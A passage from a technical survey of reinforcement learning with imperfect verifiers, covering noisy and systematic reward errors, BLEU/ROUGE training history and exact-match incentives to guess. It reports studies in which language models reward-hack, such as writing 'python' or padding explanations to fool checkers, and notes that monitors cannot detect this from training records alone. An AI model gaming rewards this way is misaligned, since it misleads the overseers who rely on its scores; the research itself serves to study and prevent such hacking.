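In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives do more damage than false negatives, by 1.4 points. The factor σ can explain this. When few responses are correct, a verifier that makes only false negatives gives very few rewards, so σ is small and each reward counts for more. By the same reasoning, false negatives should do more damage once the policy gets over half its answers right. Rad and colleagues present the result as support for their late-training formulas, although those formulas predict that false negatives do more damage. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found false positives more harmful. The average score of its model with 1.5 billion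 parameters fell from 48.4 to 46.8 with 10% false positives, and to 47.8 with 10% false negatives.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they hit single responses or whole groups. If a verifier flips every reward in a group, each advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the original, so it keeps its sign as long as p is below one half. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two cases on simple Python problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best validation score was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 when they flipped 10% of groups and 0.864 when they flipped 10% of single responses. J is 0.8 in both noisy cases, so it cannot explain the gap, though the single-response figure comes from only two runs. Single flips probably do more harm because they create differences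 in reward where none existed. In a group of eight correct responses, one false negative gets an advantage of −2.6, while flipping the whole group leaves all the rewards equal.

Rad and colleagues' claim that noise doesn't change the end point assumes there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller positive J leaves it closer to the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports a proof that corrupted rewards lead to a strictly worse policy. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by noting that the 2025 paper's experiments used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training. The losses in those experiments ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

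Two other results in their survey fit the theory less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training on random rewards, where J is zero and the theory predicts no gain. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why Qwen improved. The test questions may have been in its earlier training data, or the training algorithm may have amplified behaviours the model already had.

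### Errors that depend on the response

Most real scoring errors are systematic rather than random, meaning that they depend on a property of the question or the response. CEM, for example, accepts a list of names whenever the reference is among them. The policy can learn to produce more of the responses that the verifier wrongly accepts, so FPR and FNR are not fixed during training. A J measured before training can be badly out of date a hundred steps later.

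In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker. They trained models for 500 steps to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. The perfect checker also scored every response to track true accuracy, but those scores did not affect training. The figures below are accuracies on 500 new problems. Before training, accuracy was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

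| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula mark-up | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
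| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did limited damage. It is unclear which kind is worse, since Qwen lost slightly more from false positives and OLMo lost more from false negatives.

Systematic false negatives did almost no lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that fooled the language detector.

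Systematic false positives were much worse, and their effect depended on the trigger word. With "Certainly", the model began its response with the word and then worked through the problem mostly correctly. Soon nearly every response earned the reward, so the reward no longer distinguished better responses from worse ones and progress stalled. With "python", the model wrote code it could not run and then gave an arbitrary number as the answer. Training reinforced this habit, and true accuracy collapsed. The same pattern appeared across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

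To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern t. It is the average advantage, under the perfect checker, of the responses that contain the pattern:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here S_t is the set of responses containing t, and A* is the advantage computed from true rewards. A positive conditional advantage means responses containing t tend to be better than average. In about 60 models, each trained with a different three-word phrase as the trigger, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value did no harm, because they disappeared before training could reinforce them. For example, a model whose trigger phrase began in 12.8% of responses ended with a true reward of 0.02, while another, whose phrase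 had nearly the same conditional advantage but began in 5.9% of responses, ended at 0.89.

The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right value accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse.

Whether models learn to exploit a scoring error also depends on how reliably it occurs. When the "python" error occurred only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error, probably because a correct answer always earned 1, while a wrong answer containing "python" earned 0.5 on average. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the reason, because the trigger word was the same and conditional advantage does not depend on how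 often the error occurs.

### Why the reward curve does not reveal the problem

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a simple condition for true accuracy to fall while the reward rises. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, true accuracy is p(1 − q), and its rate of change is

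$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The first term is the gain from accepting more responses, and the second is the loss from more of the accepted ones being wrong. Accuracy falls when the loss exceeds the gain. Wrong accepted responses also create a feedback loop, because they contribute more to the next update as they become more common.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect this from the training record alone. If two tasks have the same prompts and the same verifier but differ in which accepted responses are truly correct, training produces the same record for both. Detecting the difference therefore requires checking some accepted responses independently. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty checker with the perfect one at regular intervals. Replacing it every tenth step mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the "python"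 collapse required replacing it every second step.

### Which errors the policy finds

Training cannot reinforce a scoring error that the policy never triggers. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, the model never produced the word "python", and the faulty checker did no harm.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. The exposure of a pattern is how often the starting policy produces it, multiplied by how often the verifier wrongly accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards. With 256 responses per step, as in their experiments, two patterns might compare like this:

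| Share of responses with the pattern | Share of those accepted | Undeserved rewards per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 2.3 |
| 3% | 50% | 3.8 |

The second pattern should take hold first, even though the verifier is easier to fool with the first.

The test consisted of 36 main runs, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve mathematics problems with one of seven LLM judges as the only source of reward. It covered 14 patterns of worthless answer, such as bare claims to be correct. Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on its own correct answers, with some replaced by these patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated between runs. This changed the model's initial habits while the judge's errors stayed the same, so the runs test causation and not just correlation.

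Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest starting frequency in 2. The time until exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. Of two related judges, the more accurate was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the less accurate in only one.

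Exposure predicts which loophole a model learns first, but not which ones it learns later. Once a pattern fills most of a group, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can displace it, as happened in several runs.

The main limitation is that the researchers planted the behaviours. The patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, though exposure also predicted the right pattern in six further runs, where two patterns together made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses contained any of the patterns, and none of the three runs led to exploitation. The experiment therefore shows which existing habit grows first, but not how likely such habits are to appear in ordinary training. It also covers only one small policy and 300 training steps.

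Predicting when exploitation starts is harder if the training set-up varies. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. A policy that cheated more at the start did not always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem also mattered. For example, cheating spread faster when training moved from easy problems to hard ones. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who kept these settings fixed.

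### Why hard prompts matter

In a GRPO group of eight with k rewarded responses, the mean reward is k/8. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each rewarded response an advantage of

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1 - k/8}{\sqrt{(k/8)(1-k/8)}} = \sqrt{\frac{8-k}{k}}$$

| Rewarded responses in the group | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.38 |

On a hard prompt, a worthless response that the verifier wrongly accepts may be the only one rewarded, which gives it an advantage of about 2.6. If five correct responses are also rewarded, its advantage is only 0.58, and the same update reinforces the correct responses too.

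In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 planted runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. Problems counted as hard if the original model solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. The two sets also drew on different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the result.

### What this implies for overlap scores

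None of the experiments above used EM, BLEU or ROUGE as the reward, so applying their results to these metrics is an inference. Overlap scores always give the same result for the same response and reference, so their errors are systematic. Some of these errors may still act like random noise, because the policy often cannot predict which of several correct wordings the reference uses.

Most of strict EM's errors are false negatives. In Kamalloo and colleagues' tests, it accepted 12.6% of InstructGPT's answers, although 71.4% were correct. If it accepted no wrong answers, its J was about 0.18. Because J is positive but small, the random-error theory predicts slow learning in the right direction. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that learning could speed up once the policy produces answers in the format that EM accepts. But a correct answer that is missing from the references will still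 receive no reward.

CEM and recall are riskier because extra text can trigger a false positive. Suppose a policy lists three candidates in 2% of its responses. On hard questions, its single answers are right 10% of the time, and its lists contain the reference 25% of the time. With 256 responses per step, CEM would reward about 1.3 lists per step, and a list would be 2.5 times as likely to earn the reward as a single answer. On easy questions the figures might be 70% and 85%, so listing would gain little. A policy that never lists candidates has an exposure of zero, no matter how often CEM would reward a list.

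The closest direct evidence is *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request. The model had to name the features of the request that decided the outcome, and a program could work out the true answer exactly. In one run, the reward measured only recall, the share of the deciding features that the model named. The recall reward ended at 0.974, but the true score, which also counts precision, fell from 0.731 to 0.692 as the model padded its explanations with irrelevant features. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871 on average. Token recall counts words rather than features, but it has the same weakness because extra items never lower it.

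BLEU, ROUGE and F1 give graded scores, so they have no single false-positive rate. The nearest equivalent of J is the average score of correct responses minus the average score of wrong ones in the same group. For the two answers about the drug's safety for children, ROUGE-L gives the correct answer 0.17 and the wrong one 0.92, a difference of −0.75. Training on a prompt like that moves the policy toward the wrong answer, even if the average difference over all prompts is positive.

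One advantage of graded scores over a pass mark is that they keep rewarding improvement above the threshold. Egashira and colleagues' checker gave full reward to answers within 10% of the right value, so models gained nothing from being more accurate than that. A raw ROUGE score gives a perfect copy of the reference more than a near miss. If developers instead count every ROUGE-L score above 0.3 as correct, both earn the same reward.

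## What happened when translation and summarization systems were first trained on BLEU and ROUGE?

Researchers trained translation and summarization systems on BLEU and ROUGE between 2003 and 2021, before GRPO existed. The models were small by current standards, and most produced a single sentence or a short summary. But several of the experiments also collected human ratings, so we can check whether a higher overlap score came with better text.

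### Why researchers trained on the test metric

Early neural text generators learned to predict the next word of a reference text, as in supervised fine-tuning, but researchers tested them by scoring whole outputs with BLEU or ROUGE. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two problems with this. The first, which they called "exposure bias", was that models trained only on reference prefixes had to continue their own text when tested, so early mistakes could multiply. The second was that the training loss was computed on individual words, although BLEU and ROUGE were computed on the whole output.

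Fixing exposure bias alone can make the other problem worse. An earlier method fed the model some of its own words during training but kept the reference's next word as the target. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", this method teaches it to write "walk" again, because that is the reference's fifth word. Scoring the finished sentence avoids this error.

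### Three ways to put the metric into the objective

Minimum error rate training came first, with Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*. The translation systems of that time were not single neural networks. They ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, such as how fluent the sentence was:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_m \lambda_m h_m(x,y)$$

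Here the h's are the features and the λ's are their weights. Och's method chooses the weights that give the best result on the evaluation metric. It calculates exactly how the error on a set of candidate translations changes as each weight varies, adds this up over all sentences, and picks the best value (Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit, 2008, *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*). Only the weights change, so the metric does not directly affect the features.

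Ranzato and colleagues brought the metric into the training of a whole neural network. They used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with BLEU or ROUGE-2 recall as the reward. Starting from a random policy failed, because with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words the policy almost never produced anything worth rewarding. Their algorithm, MIXER, therefore started from a model trained in the usual way and introduced the reward gradually. For an output of T words, the loss was

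$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{s} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \;-\; (R-b)\sum_{t=s+1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The first s words still came from the reference y*, and the policy generated the rest. s started at T and fell by two or three words at a time until the reward covered the whole output.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled up to 100 translations of each sentence, added the reference, and minimized the average loss over this set S:

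$$\tilde{\mathcal{R}}(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\Delta(y,y^*), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S}\pi_\theta(y'|x)^\alpha}$$

The loss Δ was the negative of a smoothed BLEU score, and α controlled how sharply Q favoured the more likely translations. Suppose three candidates have BLEU scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. If Q gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the risk is −0.50. Shifting the weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lowers it to −0.83. As in GRPO, training compares each candidate with the others for the same input.

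Both neural methods raised the scores they trained on. These papers multiply BLEU and ROUGE by 100.

| Method and task | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIXER, news headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| MIXER, German to English | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Minimum risk, Chinese to English (mean of five test sets) | BLEU | 31.75 | 38.14 |
| Minimum risk, English to French | BLEU | 29.88 | 31.30 |
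| Minimum risk, English to German | BLEU | 16.45 | 18.02 |

Ranzato and colleagues reported no human ratings, but they scored each headline model on a metric it had not been trained on. Training on BLEU raised both BLEU (from 8.16 to 9.32) and ROUGE-2 (from 13.01 to 15.1). Training on ROUGE-2 recall raised ROUGE-2 but lowered BLEU to 5.80. They took this as a reason to train on whatever metric the test uses. The result is also a warning, because a real improvement in the headlines should not have lowered BLEU by almost 30%.

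Shen and colleagues had two evaluators compare translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced them. The evaluators preferred the system trained on BLEU in about 54% of cases and the original system in about 23%, with the rest tied. The test was small, but the two evaluators gave almost the same figures. In one published example, the original system left out two Senate policy assistants and added a Chinese foreign office that wasn't in the source. The BLEU-trained system got both details right. Word overlap can be a good enough training signal to correct mistakes this large.

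### Google's translation system

Google tried the same idea on a much stronger system. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), the reward was a variant of BLEU called GLEU, designed for single sentences. It counts the matching n-grams of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall:

$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{\text{matches}}{\text{n-grams in output}},\ \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{n-grams in reference}}\right)$$

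The baseline was the mean reward of 15 sampled translations. The training objective also included the ordinary supervised objective, with a weight of 0.017, to keep training stable.

The average BLEU of single models rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French. It slipped from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German, despite a gain of about 0.4 on the development set. Wu and colleagues combined eight English-to-French models into an ensemble for the human evaluation. Raters fluent in both languages scored the translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

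| System, English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural ensemble after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, but the rating did not rise. Wu and colleagues suggest three reasons: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU may have been too small for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value. In the table, the neural ensemble beat the phrase-based system by 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points. At the same rate, 0.81 BLEU would correspond to about 0.14 rating points, and 500 sentences would probably be enough to detect a difference of that size. However, the rate may not apply here, since phrase-based and neural systems make different kinds of mistakes.

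Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model partly to produce translations of suitable length that cover the whole source sentence. Without any adjustment to how the system searched for its final translation, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the French development set from 30.3 to 32.0. Tuning the search to favour those two properties brought the original model to 31.4 and the trained one to 32.2, so about half of the apparent gain came from problems that a few search settings could also fix. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because of doubt about whether it improved real quality.

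### Did the reward matter at all?

Later results in translation were mixed. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found reinforcement learning unstable but used it to set a record on a Chinese-to-English test. A survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), concluded that strong systems were hard to improve this way.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward caused even the gains in BLEU. They trained a German-to-English system with REINFORCE and a BLEU-based reward, and its BLEU score on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

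Their explanation is that training made the policy's probabilities "peakier", meaning more concentrated on a few words. REINFORCE raises the probability of each sampled word in proportion to the reward. If every reward is positive, every sampled word is reinforced, and most sampled words already had a high probability. With a constant reward, the changes cancel out on average, but any single update is much more likely to raise the probability of the top words than to lower it. Earlier work had found that more concentrated probabilities can improve generated text by themselves.

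Choshen and colleagues also simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715. The correct word earned a reward of 2, the other leading candidates earned 1, and everything else earned 0. Within 100,000 steps, the correct word became the most likely only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely moved even after a million steps. In the real system, when the correct word was not already first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

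They also proved that the common form of minimum risk training does not maximize the expected reward. In their counterexample, the best value of the model's single parameter is 0.25, but training settles at about 0.295. This lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.5605. The proof removes a theoretical guarantee but does not show that the method works badly in practice.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied with a wider set of experiments in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained German-to-English systems on subtitles of TED talks, with BLEU as the reward. One system had already been trained on the same TED data, and the other only on a different collection.

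| Training | BLEU, familiar data | BLEU, new data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | – | 29.38 |

On familiar data, no method gained much, consistent with Choshen and colleagues' results. On new data, the reward clearly mattered. The constant reward made the probabilities peakier than any other method did, but BLEU did not improve. Subtracting the average reward also helped, probably because it lowered the probability of below-average outputs instead of raising it by a smaller amount.

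Kiegeland and Kreutzer seem right that a model can learn from the reward when it has something left to learn. But both sides measured success in BLEU and neither asked people to rate the translations, so their dispute is about whether training on BLEU raises BLEU. Some of the gain on new data may come from learning how TED translators phrase things.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

The clearest early case of a metric leading a model astray comes from summarization. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The reward r was ROUGE-L F1. For each article, the model sampled one summary y and also produced a second, ŷ, by always taking its most likely next word. The second summary served as the baseline:

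$$L_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y)\big)\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Paulus and colleagues compared three versions of the model: one with supervised training only, one that they then trained on this loss alone, and one that they trained on a mixture:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{SFT}}$$

They set γ to 0.9984 to account for the different sizes of the two losses. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had produced it.

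| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst human ratings. Its most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences towards the end. In a published example about a Formula 1 race, the summary trails off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

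That summary also gets the facts wrong. In the reference, Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg, but in the summary it is Jenson Button, who never started the race. ROUGE-L still rewards the words "has out-qualified", "finished ahead of" and "Nico Rosberg at" because it measures whether words appear in the same order as in the reference, not whether they describe the right driver.

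The supervised part of the mixed loss works rather like a KL penalty. It keeps ordinary sentences likely, while the reward influences which ones the model chooses. The mixed loss restored readability, and the mixed model still beat the supervised one on ROUGE. The raters did not score accuracy separately, so it is unclear whether the mixed loss restored that too. In the racing example, the mixed model's summary is more fluent but wrongly describes Button as a team-mate in 11 races in Bahrain.

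The choice of ROUGE version also affected the output. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

### ROUGE against a learned reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared ROUGE with a reward model that had learned from people's choices. Hired labellers read Reddit posts and picked the better of two summaries, and the project collected 64,832 such comparisons. The reward model r learned to give the preferred summary the higher score:

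$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)\big]$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two scores into a probability.

The direct comparison between ROUGE and the reward models used best-of-N selection, not reinforcement learning. A supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote N summaries of each post, with N as high as 2,048, and each metric was used to select the best one. Labellers then compared the selected summary with the human reference. This method makes the comparison fair because both metrics choose from the same model's summaries and differ only in how they rank them. As N grew, the quality of the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than the quality of those selected by the reward models. ROUGE did worse even though it scores summaries against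 the reference, which the reward models were not given.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with the labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from a model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward models agreed with the labellers on 62% of those pairs. They could also detect the kind of error in the racing summary. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

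Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human feedback and a KL penalty. Labellers preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The feedback-trained models benefited partly from writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their preference rates by only about 5 points. Their ROUGE scores were slightly lower than those of the supervised models, so selecting models by ROUGE would have favoured the ones people liked less.

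Part of the problem is the quality of the references. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, labellers rated the references 5.54 out of 7 on average and the first three sentences of each article 6.23. The opening sentences were longer, but they still scored slightly higher after adjusting for length, at 5.68. A model that reproduced every reference perfectly would get the highest possible ROUGE score, yet its summaries would be no better than the first three sentences of each article.

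### How a weak optimizer hides a metric's flaws

Minimum error rate training was unlikely to lead to translations that exploited a flaw in the metric, because it could only re-rank translations the system had already produced. In the experiments of Choshen and colleagues, REINFORCE mostly raised the probability of words that the model already ranked near the top. Wu and colleagues at Google also kept a supervised term in the objective, which kept the model closer to the reference translations.

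Best-of-N search shows the effect of optimization strength. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's summaries is a string of fragments with a very high ROUGE score. A best-of-16 search will include such a summary only 0.16% of the time, so ROUGE will look safe. With the same model and metric, a best-of-2,048 search will include one 18.5% of the time.

Even best-of-2,048 stays fairly close to the starting model. Its KL divergence from that model is log N − (N−1)/N, or about 6.6, while one of the policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained with PPO reached 250. The gap shows how much more room reinforcement learning has to find unusual outputs, but it doesn't measure the difference in optimization strength, because PPO moves further from the starting model to reach the same reward.

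Weak optimization also makes Google's flat human ratings hard to interpret. The higher BLEU scores might not have reflected better translations, or training might have changed the translations too little for anyone to notice. For the same reason, the lack of obvious reward hacking in early translation systems is poor evidence that BLEU is safe under stronger training.

### The move to learned rewards

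These results gave researchers a reason to learn the reward from human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues recount that in 2019 a group led by Florian Böhm trained a reward function on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred summaries from a policy trained with this reward to summaries from one trained on ROUGE. Researchers later trained translation systems on learned metrics too, as in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023).

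Over-optimization also occurred with learned rewards. When Stiennon and colleagues trained against an earlier version of their reward model with a weaker KL penalty, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until those with higher predicted quality tended to be the ones people liked less. Their final reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher about 65% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

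Learned rewards also took a lot of labour and computation. Labelling the training data took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning on the largest model used about 320 GPU-days. An overlap score needs only reference answers and almost no computation, which helps explain why researchers returned to BLEU as a reward in 2025.

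## What does exact match teach a model?

BLEU and ROUGE lost ground to learned rewards, but exact match (EM) remains common. Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, describe it as the standard reward for question answering. Because EM rewards only the reference string, the expected reward for a string s is the probability that the reference is that string:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{EM}(s)] = P(s \text{ is correct}) \times P(\text{the reference uses the wording } s \mid s \text{ is correct})$$

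Training can raise the first factor by making the policy more accurate, and the second by making it better at predicting the form of the references, which is usually a short phrase with nothing added.

Suppose the question is when *Frankenstein* first appeared. The policy is sure of the year, 1818, but gives only a 25% chance to 1 January, the correct day. Its expected reward depends on how much detail the references in the dataset tend to give:

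| Answer | 70% of references give only the year | 90% of references give the full date |
|---|---|---|
| 1818 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 January 1818 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 1818, probably in January | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the policy gets more reward on average by guessing a day than by giving only the year, to which it assigns high probability. The qualified answer best reflects the information the policy has, but it gets no reward in either case. Many set-ups apply EM only to the text between two answer tags, so the model can reason at length first, but it still can't qualify the answer itself without losing the reward.

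### Guessing and abstaining

If a policy has a chance p of guessing the right string, a guess scores p on average under exact match, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above 0.

Exact match also favours guessing over abstaining during training. Suppose a policy guesses in a share g of its responses to a question and abstains in the rest. A guess earns p on average and an abstention earns 0, so the average reward is gp. Guesses therefore score p(1 − g) above the average, and abstentions score gp below it. The policy moves towards guessing until it no longer abstains. In a GRPO group of eight with one lucky guess, that guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven responses get −0.38 each, whether they are wrong or admit ignorance.

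Exact match pushes a model only weakly towards guessing when it has almost no chance of being right. If the question is a stranger's birthday, a group of eight random guesses includes the right date only about 2% of the time. The other 98% of groups have no rewarded response and don't change the policy, but no group pushes it towards abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They prove that if a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests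 will therefore favour models that guess. *Nature* published a later version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models.

The proof shows which behaviour scores best, but not how many of a model's hallucinations come from grading. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model can learn to state falsehoods before any reinforcement learning, by imitating the statistics of its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. EM would then reinforce a behaviour the model already has.

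### Penalties for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

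which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, at 0.75 it is 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and at 0.9 it is 9.

| Chance of being right | EM | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on it. A single model can then adapt and do well at every threshold, whereas if the threshold were hidden, a cautious model would score best at some thresholds and a less cautious one at others.

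The model has to know how likely it is to be right, which is difficult. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers and found that they reported the highest confidence when they were fabricating. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than guessing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a less extreme pattern, in which hallucinated answers usually came with lower confidence than correct ones but were often still high in confidence.

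These results come from models as developers released them, and training can make a model's confidence a better guide to whether its answers are right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewarded a model for stating accurate confidence levels. On difficult mathematics problems, the model's stated confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones better than it had before this training, and better than other leading models' confidence did. So poor self-knowledge may partly result from training that didn't reward it.

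A choice between answering and abstaining is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A person who doesn't know a birthday may still know that it falls in autumn. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to give a less specific answer when they are unsure. The paper mentions a risk that models will become vaguer, or abstain more, about people and places that are rare in their training data.

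With string matching, the penalty would also fall on correct answers in the wrong words. Suppose a policy's answer is 95% likely to be correct, and EM accepts the wording of a correct answer 80% of the time. The chance of a reward is then 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. At t = 0.9 the expected score is −1.4, so the policy would learn to say "I don't know" even though its answer is probably correct. The penalty therefore needs a grader that rarely rejects correct answers.

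### A search model trained on three rewards

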